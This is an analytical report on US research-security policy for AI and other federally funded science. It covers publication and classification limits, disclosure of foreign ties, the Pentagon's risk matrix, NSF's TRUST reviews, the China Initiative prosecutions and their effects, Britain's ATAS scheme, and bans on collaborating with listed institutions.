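The White House's public access policy, by contrast, favors openness. Since 2013 the large funding agencies have had to make the papers they fund freely available, but they could let publishers charge for access during the first year. In August 2022 OSTP told agencies to end the delay and gave them until the end of 2025 to comply. NIH's version began in July 2025. The data behind a paper must normally be released with it, subject to privacy, security and other legal restrictions, so the policy doesn't override classification or the other controls. It does prevent ordinary results from being kept behind a paywall, but paywalls were never much of an obstacle to foreign intelligence services.

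The Congressional Research Service described the policy as current in May 2025. The argument in 2026 has mostly been about who pays. NSF's draft grant guide would have stopped scientists from using grant money for publication costs or conference travel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Research at Risk*. A separate proposal from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets government-wide grant rules, would have banned spending on journal subscriptions. That proposal was still pending in August, when the Association for Psychological Science (APS, 2026) warned that it would automatically apply to NSF's grant holders.

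NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals by early December, according to *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026). The ban on publication costs may be among them. Such a ban would leave the public access requirement in place, and authors can usually meet it by putting their accepted manuscript in a free repository. But publishing in journals that charge authors would become harder. This would affect AI researchers less than most, since they tend to post their papers online long before a journal or conference accepts them.

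### One project, five results

Suppose the Pentagon gives a university an applied research grant to train a model that finds damaged bridges in aerial photographs. Some of the photographs are public, and the Army supplies the rest and marks them as controlled. A separate contract then pays for a prototype that Army engineers can fly on a drone.

| Result | Main rules | Likely answer | Unclear point |
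|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | NSDD-189, public access policy | Publish, with a free copy available immediately | Whether the prototype contract's approval clause reaches work done under the grant |
| Code | Export exemptions | Release the training code | Whether code for the drone counts as research or as part of the military product |
| Dataset | Public access policy, controlled unclassified information | Release the public photographs if their licences allow it, and withhold the Army's | Whether the labels that students added to the Army's photographs are also controlled |
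| Model weights | No publication rule written specifically for them | Release them if the model learned only from public photographs | Whether weights trained on controlled photographs are themselves controlled |
| Prototype | Contract terms, export controls, possibly classification | Withhold unless the Army approves | How much of the design the paper may describe |

The weights are the hardest case. They are neither source code that a person can read nor raw data in the ordinary sense. The 2022 policy requires agencies to make public the factual records that other scientists need to check a result. It does not name weights, though a reader could well need them to check this result. If the university publishes the weights for anyone to download, the export exemption for published information should apply. Commerce also left published weights out of its short-lived 2025 attempt to license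 exports of the most capable models. If the university instead sends unpublished weights to one foreign partner, it can't rely on that exemption and would have to show that it intends to publish them or that no licence is necessary.

Training on the Army's photographs makes it harder to tell whether the model may be published, because no general rule sets how much controlled material a model must retain before its weights become controlled too. The safest course would be to train two models, release the one trained only on public photographs, and give the other to the Army. That costs more, and the public model will probably be less accurate.

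The prototype also affects who can do the work. A Chinese doctoral student can help with the paper and the public model under the fundamental research exemption, but may need a licence to see controlled details of the drone system. The university should therefore separate the prototype from the open research from the start, with different contracts, files and possibly staff. If the two are mixed, it may not find out until the thesis defence that half a chapter needs Army approval.

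### What the Constitution lets the government stop

Most of these rules depend on a link to the government, such as its money, its data or a patent application. People who agree to secrecy have few constitutional arguments against it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, even though the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that his book contained no classified information. The harder question is whether the government can stop a researcher who has made no such promise from publishing.

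Under the First Amendment, courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a government order that forbids publication in advance. The Supreme Court established this in *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931 and applied it to military secrets in 1971, when the government tried and failed to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe the test from that case as whether publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". That phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence. The Court's own short opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

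The government did win once, temporarily, in 1979, when a federal district judge in Wisconsin blocked The Progressive, a political magazine, from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons from the moment it comes into existence. This rule, often called "born secret", applies even if nobody has stamped the document and its author has never worked for the government. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.

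*Progressive* is a weak precedent because it was decided by a single trial judge, whose decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional. The case also shows that an injunction against one magazine may not keep information secret, since the information came out elsewhere while the magazine was restrained.

Mark and Scher examine whether the government could classify AI research in the same way. They think doing so would be sound policy, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their doubts about whether classification would be legal therefore deserve some weight.

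Mark and Scher think the administration would first need a new law to classify AI research in general, because they find no existing power to do so. Agencies can already classify results that the government owns or controls. Courts now expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act is the obvious substitute, but it lets the president secure supplies for national defence, and using it to suppress papers would be a stretch.

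A new law would have to survive the First Amendment. Labeling a private paper secret doesn't by itself stop anyone from publishing it, as the Pentagon Papers showed, so the government would have to ask a court for an order. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government could point to the weapon's known effects. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, however grave. A court would be more likely to accept a narrow order against a paper with working instructions for an attack than a ban on a whole field, such as more efficient training methods.

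Mark and Scher also distinguish algorithms from weights. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the licensing rules that stopped him from publishing the source code of his encryption program, and federal judges in the 1990s agreed that the code was a form of scientific expression. The government relaxed its rules before the Supreme Court could consider the case. Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms, which people write, read and teach, probably have First Amendment protection, but that weights probably don't, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to explain an idea. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Bernstein's case gives this comparison limited support because it was about source code.

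If they are right, the government could more easily stop the release of a model than the publication of the paper behind it. It could require developers to get approval before release. Courts tend to accept licensing schemes that have clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and that require the government to justify a refusal.

Nuclear secrecy also benefits from a physical constraint, because a bomb requires uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge. Much AI research requires very little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A secrecy law could restrain American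 researchers who want to publish under their own names, but it would do little to stop someone elsewhere from making the same discovery.

### The argument for tighter categories

The case for changing the system is strongest for military research. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese institutions. Just over half involved institutions affiliated with China's defence research and industry. The committee criticised Pentagon officials who believe that fundamental research should stay open if it is neither classified nor controlled. In its view, that position ignores how far China's government directs science towards military goals.

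In one of the committee's examples, American scientists worked with a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory on nitrogen, as fundamental research. The committee says this allegedly led to advances in powerful explosives and contributed to China's nuclear weapons programme. If so, a definition based on whether scientists ordinarily publish such results would have missed the danger. AI poses the same difficulty, because a general method for recognising objects can appear in an ordinary conference paper and also be used in a targeting system.

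The count of papers is less persuasive as an argument for secrecy. It measures collaboration, and anyone could have read the papers whether or not a Chinese scientist had helped write them. The Chinese partners also gained early access and practical know-how, which a ban on certain partners would address but a publication rule mostly wouldn't. The committee's own bill, the SAFE Research Act, is largely about partners and disclosure. It would cut off federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with institutions that pose a security risk and are controlled by a foreign adversary.

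Scientists who oppose an intermediate category object mainly to its vagueness. A researcher can find out whether a project is classified before joining it, but not whether an official will later consider a result "sensitive", so cautious universities would hold back far more than the government needs. The National Research Council argued after September 2001 that badly designed limits can also obstruct people who would put the information to good use, including those working on defences. The White House acknowledges in its strategy that over-classification already keeps useful experts out of national security work.

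Corson's four conditions are still a good way to test the argument. Much of AI easily meets the first two, because methods move from paper to product within months and many have military uses. The condition that the United States be the only source is much harder to meet when Chinese laboratories publish heavily on the same subjects. A project that meets all four conditions is a candidate for classification, which agencies are already supposed to consider before they award the money. If nobody at the agency funding the nitrogen research could have foreseen the explosives before the award, an official applying a new "sensitive" label would probably have missed them too.

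## Checking researchers' foreign ties before and after an award

The government seldom restricts what funded scientists publish, so it mostly protects fundamental research by checking the scientists. Agencies ask applicants about their foreign jobs, money and collaborators, compare the answers with other records, and then fund the project, fund it with conditions or refuse. The current system dates from the last week of President Trump's first term. On January 14, 2021, the White House (2021) issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) to protect government-supported research from "foreign government interference and exploitation". The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added a ban on certain foreign talent recruitment programmes. It also forbids agencies to target or stigmatize people by race, ethnicity or national origin when they enforce these rules.

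Suppose a computer scientist at an American university applies to the Pentagon for a grant to make image-recognition models harder to fool. She was born in China and is now a US citizen. In the past five years she has written two papers with a researcher at a Chinese university that is a restricted entity, meaning it is on a US government list that limits dealings with it. Another Chinese university, which is not on any such list, has paid her to teach a summer course. She did both openly, and neither is related to the new project.

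### What she has to disclose

According to GAO, the five largest funders of outside research all ask for biographical details of the key people on a project, a list of their other research support, and a certification that they are not involved with prohibited organizations. Unpaid and honorary posts count too. The agencies are looking for conflicts of interest, which are financial stakes that could directly and significantly affect the research. They are also looking for conflicts of commitment, in which a researcher owes incompatible duties to different employers, such as two universities that each expect most of a professor's time.

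Agencies used to have their own disclosure forms, and researchers could easily misjudge what each agency required. Under NSPM-33, agencies had to standardize the forms. By August 2025, four of the five agencies had adopted common forms, and NIH planned to follow in January 2026. University officials told GAO that this had made disclosure clearer and less burdensome.

The forms cover the people essential to a project, usually the professors leading it. Our applicant's doctoral students may write most of the code without filling in a form. The university submits the application and must make sure that certain researchers take research security training. If it is large enough, it must also run a security programme that includes cybersecurity.

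The Pentagon and NSF compare a researcher's answers about her foreign ties with public and commercial data. A Pentagon reviewer may look at her papers, CV, university web pages and social media posts. NIH and NASA normally run these checks only after someone raises a suspicion, so an omission that could delay a grant at one agency might go unnoticed at another.

### Talent recruitment programmes

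Many governments pay scientists to move or return home. China's Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, became notorious in the United States partly because its part-time version let professors keep their American jobs.

The Justice Department published the terms of one such arrangement when it prosecuted Charles Lieber, then the chair of Harvard's chemistry department. Wuhan University of Technology offered him up to $50,000 a month, about $158,000 in living expenses, and more than $1.5 million to set up a laboratory in Wuhan. In return, he was to work for the university at least nine months a year, train its young teachers and doctoral students, and apply for patents and publish papers in its name. None of those terms required him to steal anything. The American funders would object that he had been paid twice for the same working time, and that Wuhan might get the credit and the patents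 for work they had funded.

US law bans participation in "malign" programmes. The definition, which the Department of War (2026) reproduces in its guide for reviewers, has three parts, and an arrangement must meet all of them. The first is some benefit from a foreign country or an organization connected with one. Cash counts, but so do research funding, free travel, career opportunities and honorific titles. The second is a sponsor in a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), or a university or programme on a Pentagon list. The third is that the researcher, in exchange for the benefit, does or accepts at least one of the following:

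- transfers American intellectual property or unpublished information without permission;
- has to recruit other people into the programme;
- takes a foreign post, or sets up a laboratory or company, in breach of the terms of a federal grant;
- cannot leave the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
- has too little capacity left for the federal grant, or must do work that substantially duplicates it;
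- must win money from the foreign government's funding agencies, with the foreign host as the recipient;
- must leave the American employer or funder out of the acknowledgements when the rules require them;
- must hide the arrangement from the employer or the funder;
- has any other conflict of interest or commitment that the grant forbids.

The summer course meets the first two parts of the definition because a university in China paid for it, so whether it was malign depends on the contract. If the contract only required her to teach for six weeks, and her own university approved, the course was not malign. A clause requiring her to send two students to Wuhan every year would make it malign, even if she never sent any. Researchers take a risk when they sign contracts in a language their university's lawyers can't read.

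### How the Pentagon rates the risk

Pentagon reviewers use a table called a decision matrix. They look at four kinds of foreign tie and decide which row each one falls into, without assigning points or adding up a total.

| Tie | Pentagon may not fund | Pentagon must reduce the risk first (ties in the past five years) |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | The applicant is in a malign programme now | The applicant was in one, or a co-author is in one |
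| Money | – | The applicant received funding from a country of concern or an organization it controls |
| Patents | – | Someone filed a patent on US-funded work in a country of concern before filing in the United States, or the applicant shares a patent with someone at a restricted entity |
| Restricted entities | The project involves working with one or paying one | The applicant held a post at one, or a co-author does |

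Our applicant falls into the last column twice, once for her co-author and once for her summer pay. Read literally, the definition of a foreign entity of concern covers any organization subject to the Chinese government's jurisdiction, so almost any Chinese employer would qualify. Neither tie is enough to reject her. The Department of War tells its reviewers that co-authorship alone is not enough reason to deny funding, and that international collaborations outside the four categories need no special measures. But if she had named this co-author as a partner in the new project, the department could not have funded it without a waiver.

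The Defense Department's current risk matrix for fundamental research dates from March 9, 2026, according to Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*. Emory University's *DoD 2025 Risk-Based Decision Matrix for Fundamental Research* describes the previous version, which treated posts at institutions on three lists differently depending on their dates, reaching back to the ten years before October 2019. The 2026 matrix uses thirteen lists but mostly ignores anything more than five years old, which makes it easier to apply. Reviewers use the lists as they stand on the day of the review, so a researcher can run into trouble over a paper even if the co-author's university was on none of the lists when it appeared.

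### The same application at NSF and the Energy Department

The National Science Foundation's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) sets out a review process with three branches. In the first two, security staff check whether the senior researchers have current posts or support that cause concern, and whether they have failed to disclose anything. In the third, a team of five or six, mostly NSF programme staff and subject experts, then considers whether the research has foreseeable national security uses. The first branch might not pick up our applicant's summer job, because it is over. The third could still raise a concern, because the method has obvious military uses.

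NSF applies TRUST only to proposals it is close to funding, after its scientific reviewers have judged them. *Getting to 'Yes'* (Zhang, 2024) reports that Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's research security chief, described the aim as getting to "yes". She worried that researchers NSF turned down might find the money elsewhere. Congress had asked NSF for a list of sensitive research areas. On JASON's advice, the agency replied that a list could be counterproductive because it might restrict harmless projects and miss less obvious dangers.

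Case-by-case review takes time, and NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds over 11,000. Keiser told Zhang's audience of science advisers that her office was "very nervous" about reviewing all of them this way. NSF began a pilot with quantum research in the 2025 budget year. When GAO reported in January 2026, the pilot still covered only quantum proposals, and AI was among the fields planned for later. Kelvin Droegemeier, a former head of OSTP, warned that applicants can write proposals to avoid triggering the third branch, and that the worrying part of the work may then appear only in annual reports, which get less scrutiny. Keiser answered that programme officers were increasingly bringing concerns to her office, and that most turned out to be harmless or easy to fix.

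The Energy Department starts earlier, with its research security office assessing each funding announcement before publication so that applicants for riskier topics have to send more documents. The office then reviews the proposals and keeps reviewing projects while they run, working closely with the department's intelligence office. At the national laboratories, a separate matrix rates research topics red, yellow or green and sets the controls for each. Michael Witherell, who directs the unclassified Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, argued for rating topics in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) because "if you try to protect everything, you protect nothing." He also described vetting every foreign national who asks for access, with extra checks for those associated with countries of concern.

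### Conditions, refusals and appeals

Agencies treat disclosed foreign ties differently from hidden ones. If an applicant has disclosed a tie, the agency negotiates with her university. NSF might require extra training or more frequent reports, restrict her travel, or have her give up a source of foreign money. NIH can require her to make a financial conflict public, change the research plan or sell the investment. The Energy Department can add special terms to the award. All of them can ask the university to replace her, which amounts to a refusal if the project is built around her idea.

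Some training and a promise to take no more Chinese pay during the grant would probably be enough for the two papers and the summer course. The Pentagon leaves that decision to each programme, so the Navy and the Air Force could decide differently.

If an agency wants to remove a researcher, the university can appeal. At the Pentagon, the appeal goes to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Energy Department has a formal reconsideration process. NSF had no separate appeals procedure for its pilot and expected to use its ordinary ones. The right to appeal usually belongs to the university because it holds the grant. People GAO interviewed said universities may put their relationship with a funder ahead of defending one professor. NIH officials said researchers could use their appeals process directly, but none had. According to AAU, an association of research universities,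 Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify individuals it suspects of knowingly dealing with institutions on one of its lists, and to give them a way to appeal.

Hiding a foreign tie is more serious. The agency may end the grant or bar the researcher from federal funding, and it may also refer the case to its inspector general or the police. Knowingly making a material false statement to the government is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. In December 2020, GAO recommended that the Pentagon and the Energy Department adopt written procedures for handling non-disclosure. Both agreed, but neither had a final procedure as of August 2025. NASA dissolved the office that was supposed to write its rules for reducing risk.

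### Checks after the award

Participants in a Pentagon project have to show every year that they have not joined a malign programme. A department memorandum of January 7, 2026 goes further, requiring yearly spot-checks of all fundamental research awards that carry security conditions and at least 25% of the rest, according to AIP's FYI newsletter, *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026). If the department chooses at random among the awards without such conditions, one of them lasting three years has about a 58% chance of being checked at least once.

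The memorandum also creates a shared repository of risk reviews, so the Army can see what the Navy found. This should stop two branches of the same department from putting different conditions on the same professor, but it could also carry an uncorrected mistake from one review into all later ones. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* adds that officials will develop automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable".

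### Why most flags would be wrong

Automated vetting makes it cheap to screen everyone, but when few people are hiding foreign ties, the software can wrongly flag far more people than it correctly catches. Suppose the Pentagon screens 10,000 researchers, of whom 20 are hiding serious foreign ties. The software catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they are fairly favorable to the software.

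It catches 18 of the 20, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,980, which is 499 people. Of the 517 researchers it flags, only about one in 29 has done anything wrong.

| Researchers hiding ties | False-alarm rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 200 | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |

Even if hidden ties are ten times as common, nearly three quarters of the flags are wrong. A second review by a person helps a lot. If reviewers clear 95% of the innocent researchers and keep 90% of the guilty ones on the list, about 25 innocent and 16 guilty researchers remain from the first row. An agency could manage that many files, but if it punished everyone still on the list, most of those punished would be innocent.

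Even if no official is prejudiced, false alarms can fall mostly on one group, which the average rate doesn't show. If 2,000 of the 10,000 have Chinese collaborators, and the software wrongly flags 20% of them but only 1.25% of the rest, the overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but about 400 of the 500 people wrongly flagged have Chinese collaborators. Matching names makes this worse, because thousands of scientists can share a Chinese name once it is written in Latin letters.

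Agencies can keep screening researchers, but they should treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, which is roughly what the Pentagon's matrix and TRUST do on paper. Good sources also help. GAO found that in NIH's data, cases referred by universities generally involved violations, while those from the FBI or NIH staff had more mixed results. A university can read the contract and talk to the professor before it refers anyone.

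### The China Initiative prosecutions

The government tried a harsher approach in November 2018, when the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to fight Chinese economic espionage. The initiative covered hackers and company insiders but became best known for its cases against professors. It led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Prosecutors typically accused the professors of failing to disclose a Chinese post or grant, without alleging that they had passed on secrets.

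The prosecutions had mixed results at best. A jury convicted Lieber in December 2021 of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences, and he served two days in prison and six months of home confinement. Song Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to false statements and was sentenced to 37 months in prison. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a jury failed to reach a verdict. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, but an appeals court overturned his last remaining conviction in 2024 because prosecutors had not shown that his omission was material to any federal funding decision.

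Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on the day the White House issued NSPM-33. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later prosecutors dropped the case, after Energy Department officials said he had not been required to disclose the ties. Common forms that list exactly what an applicant must report should make researchers less likely to omit required information and prosecutors less likely to charge them over ties they did not have to disclose.

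MIT Technology Review, which compiled a database of China Initiative cases in 2021, found that courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants. That slightly understates the prosecutors' success, because many of the accused lived in China and never faced trial. Holden Thorp, the editor of the Science journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that there was very little evidence that anyone had transferred actual trade secrets to China early. The Justice Department closed the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no sign of bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but accepted that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful impression of bias. The department continued to bring cases against people suspected of working for foreign states.

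### The effect on scientists and their work

In the best-known survey, Xie, Lin and colleagues questioned 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, and an earlier version, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), gives the details. Of the scientists surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid of conducting research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again, and engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to feel this way.

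These figures are probably too high. The survey was voluntary, and its sponsor was the Asian American Scholar Forum, which was founded in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues warn that the selection of participants and their wish to give expected answers would exaggerate the harm. Two similar surveys had comparable results but may well share these weaknesses. The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages. Of the 445 who meant to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on the forms. Rules meant to catch people who lie therefore seem to frighten researchers who might make an honest mistake, such as getting a date wrong.

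Also, scientists who think about leaving may not do so. Xie and colleagues used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to estimate how many Chinese-origin scientists had moved back to China. The number had been rising steadily for years, and after 2018 it rose faster in every field except the life sciences, but it remained very small compared with the number who stayed. Fear aside, China's growing research budgets were attracting scientists. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran an AI laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, went back to lead an AI institute at Peking University. No study can measure how much fear contributed to a decision like his.

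The NIH investigations began in 2018 and involved at least 214 scientists by July 2021. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had collaborated only with colleagues in other countries. The two groups followed parallel trends before the investigations. Afterwards, the first group's output of papers fell by about 2% relative to the second's, and citations to its work fell by about 10%.

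Almost none of those 35,140 people were under investigation, so the study mostly measures how the investigations affected other scientists. In interviews, scientists described giving up Chinese collaborators, students and equipment, and changing topics as a result. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the work got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite it. The decline began in 2019 and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. The pandemic doesn't explain either pattern, though it may have contributed to the decline, since China's restrictions were unusually severe. The study covers medicine and biology. Computer scientists publish faster and need less shared equipment, so they might have reacted differently.

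The second study, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covers computing as well as the other sciences and engineering. It matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After 2019 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second.

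Some of the 17.5% loss may come from researchers not applying, rather than from agencies refusing applications. The data cover only awards, and nearly half of the Chinese-origin grant holders in the survey wanted to stop applying. The two causes call for different remedies, because an agency that corrects biased refusals still can't fund proposals that professors were too frightened to write.

Many scientists changed subject, and on average those who did lost less money. Li and colleagues found that switching did not help Asian scientists, younger ones, or those in the fields with the highest dropout rates, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. These results might count as a success if the policy aimed to move sensitive work away from people with Chinese ties, but they look more like a failure if it aimed to keep good people working on strategically important subjects.

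The costs of these rules are uncertain but have been estimated. Nobody has produced comparable figures for the benefits. Alexander Angert of the FBI told the National Academies workshop that far fewer researchers with suspected links to the Chinese military now work in the United States, and that the rules make illicit activity harder to carry out and easier to spot. He also said that China had adapted, for example by hiding the source of its funding and getting results through third parties. Jason Day, who works on research security at the Pentagon, saw an urgent need to understand what the policies achieve.

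### Safeguards against discrimination

Members of Congress asked GAO whether the reviews are fair. GAO checked the Pentagon, the Energy Department, NASA, NIH and NSF for five safeguards: written procedures, demographic data, several levels of review, staff training and a public commitment by the agency's leaders. All five agencies involve several people in each decision, but they differ on the other safeguards. NASA and NIH, for example, gave no training on discrimination in these reviews. GAO's main finding is that no agency had checked whether its safeguards work.

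Only NIH had data that GAO could use to look for bias. From 2017 to 2024, NIH received 657 allegations, 570 of them involving China, and most of the scientists concerned were Asian. NIH considers this unsurprising, given how actively China recruits Asian scientists. GAO compared how often cases ended in serious violations and found no significant difference between races. If NIH had been pursuing Asian scientists on weaker evidence, one would expect a smaller share of their cases to end that way.

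That is evidence in NIH's favour, but it covers only people who were already under suspicion, and NIH itself decided which violations were serious. It can't show whether anyone looked equally hard for undisclosed posts in Germany, for example. The other four agencies don't collect usable data and don't plan to. They cited the cost, legal obstacles, and the worry that asking researchers about their race would alarm them.

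GAO recommended that all five agencies assess their safeguards. NASA and NIH agreed, and NSF said it would consider the idea for the next phase of TRUST. The Pentagon did not comment. The Energy Department refused, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination and its civil rights office had reviewed it. GAO answered that a well-designed process can still go wrong in use, and that the department has no way of knowing whether its own has. The department's position is weak because it asks people to trust the design. NIH had earlier gone furthest in conceding a problem. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the politics of health research, quotes NIH's director at the time, Monica Bertagnolli, as acknowledging that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

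### Britain's clearance by subject

Britain checks many foreign researchers before they arrive, whoever is paying for the work. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, or ATAS, the Foreign Office vets postgraduate students and, since 2021, researchers who need a visa to work on subjects that could help someone develop advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. The long list of subjects includes AI and computer science. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and a few other countries are exempt.

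The applicant describes the planned research, past work and sources of funding, and waits several weeks for a decision. The visa application fails without a certificate. Each certificate covers one project or course at one institution, so a student who changes topic substantially may need another. Certificate refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 1,104 in 2022, according to Foreign Office figures that The Guardian published in 2023. Part of the increase must come from extending the scheme to researchers. Applicants usually learn little about why they failed, so outsiders can't judge how many of the refusals were justified.

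The nearest American equivalent to Britain's ATAS is a 2020 presidential proclamation that keeps out certain Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions supporting China's military. Exclusion depends mainly on where a person has studied or worked, while under ATAS the Foreign Office also looks closely at what the person will do. A mathematician and a missile engineer from the same Chinese university could therefore get different answers in Britain. To distinguish between them, the Foreign Office has to keep the kind of sensitive-subject list that NSF advised Congress against.

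ATAS would check our applicant's foreign doctoral students, whom the Pentagon's matrix leaves out. It would not check the applicant herself, even if she had an undeclared laboratory in Wuhan, because a British citizen doesn't need a visa.

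## Barring work with listed foreign institutions

A reviewer who weighs a scientist's foreign ties has to decide how much each tie matters. A ban on listed institutions removes most of that judgment. If a partner's employer is on the list, the funder refuses the proposal, even if the scientist fully disclosed the partnership and the subject is harmless. If the computer scientist with the listed co-author proposed to work with him on software that recognises bird calls, the funder would have to refuse, just as it would if they proposed to work on missile guidance.

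The lists used to matter less in research. *Collaborations with Institutions on the Federal Restricted Parties List* (2024), a university's memo to its researchers, explained that funders would consider two Pentagon lists when assessing proposals. In 2026 the Pentagon and NSF both moved to outright bans.

A ban is predictable and easy to apply, and it gives reviewers little discretion to act on prejudice. But its effectiveness depends on the quality of the lists, and officials created most of them to control something other than research.

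### Where the names come from

Two of the four main lists are named after sections of the annual defence policy laws that created them.

| List | Who makes it | Why a name goes on it | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1286 list | Pentagon | A foreign academic institution does things that make misuse of US-funded research more likely | Protecting military-funded research |
| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | A Chinese company active in the United States belongs to China's military or contributes to its defence industry | Exposing military companies and keeping them out of Pentagon supply chains |
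| Entity List | Commerce Department, with other departments | Specific facts point to activities against US security or foreign policy interests | Limiting exports |
| Covered List | Federal Communications Commission (FCC), acting on findings by Congress or security agencies | Equipment or a service poses an unacceptable security risk | Keeping risky equipment out of American networks |

Only the Section 1286 list was made with universities in mind. In July 2026 the Department of War published an updated version naming 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The department says it has confirmed that they engage in the kinds of activities described in the table, but its announcement gives no evidence about any particular institution. According to the University of Illinois, the update added more than 25 names, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences,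 which runs about a hundred research institutes. The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* reports that Fudan University, another leading civilian institution, is also on the list. In the defence law for 2026, Congress renewed a bar on Pentagon funding for researchers who receive support from a listed institution, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*.

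The Section 1260H list consists of companies, including Baidu, which develops AI models. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) counts 65 additions in the latest update (17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries) and ten removals. Morrison Foerster's *DOD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) notes that a listing does not by itself forbid exports to the company. The evidence for a listing can be thin. In 2021 a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's designation of the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier version of this list. The Pentagon had relied mainly on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder.

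If a university is on the Entity List, an American exporter needs a licence to send it controlled goods, software or technology, and the Commerce Department often reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The listing doesn't stop anyone from sending the university a published paper.

The Covered List is the oddest of the lists to apply to scientists because it mostly covers products. In July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices, according to Georgia Tech's *Foreign Influence*. These entries don't name an organization that a scientist could work with. Read literally, the inverter entry might make every foreign inverter manufacturer a restricted entity, which NSF is very unlikely to intend.

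### NSF announces a ban

NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a July 8, 2026 letter to the research community, announced a ban for the 2027 budget year, which began in October. Scientists may not use NSF money to do research with a listed entity or any of its employees. Senior people on a project also may not hold a position at a listed entity or accept research support from one during the award.

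The second rule also applies to activities outside the funded project. A professor with an NSF grant for computer vision could not keep an honorary post at Fudan, even if she only lectured there on the history of mathematics. But under the letter's wording, she could still write a paper with a Fudan colleague, as long as NSF wasn't paying for the work.

Senior researchers and an official of their university will have to certify compliance when submitting a proposal. NSF also expects the university to find and deal with any prohibited activity before spending the money.

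NSF had designed its TRUST reviews to reduce risks so that it could approve projects. In its letter, NSF concludes that reducing the risk "is not sufficient" for listed entities. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, describes this as a move away from balancing security risks against the benefits of collaboration. NSF also cites consistency as a reason. If it follows the Pentagon's approach, universities have one rule to learn instead of two.

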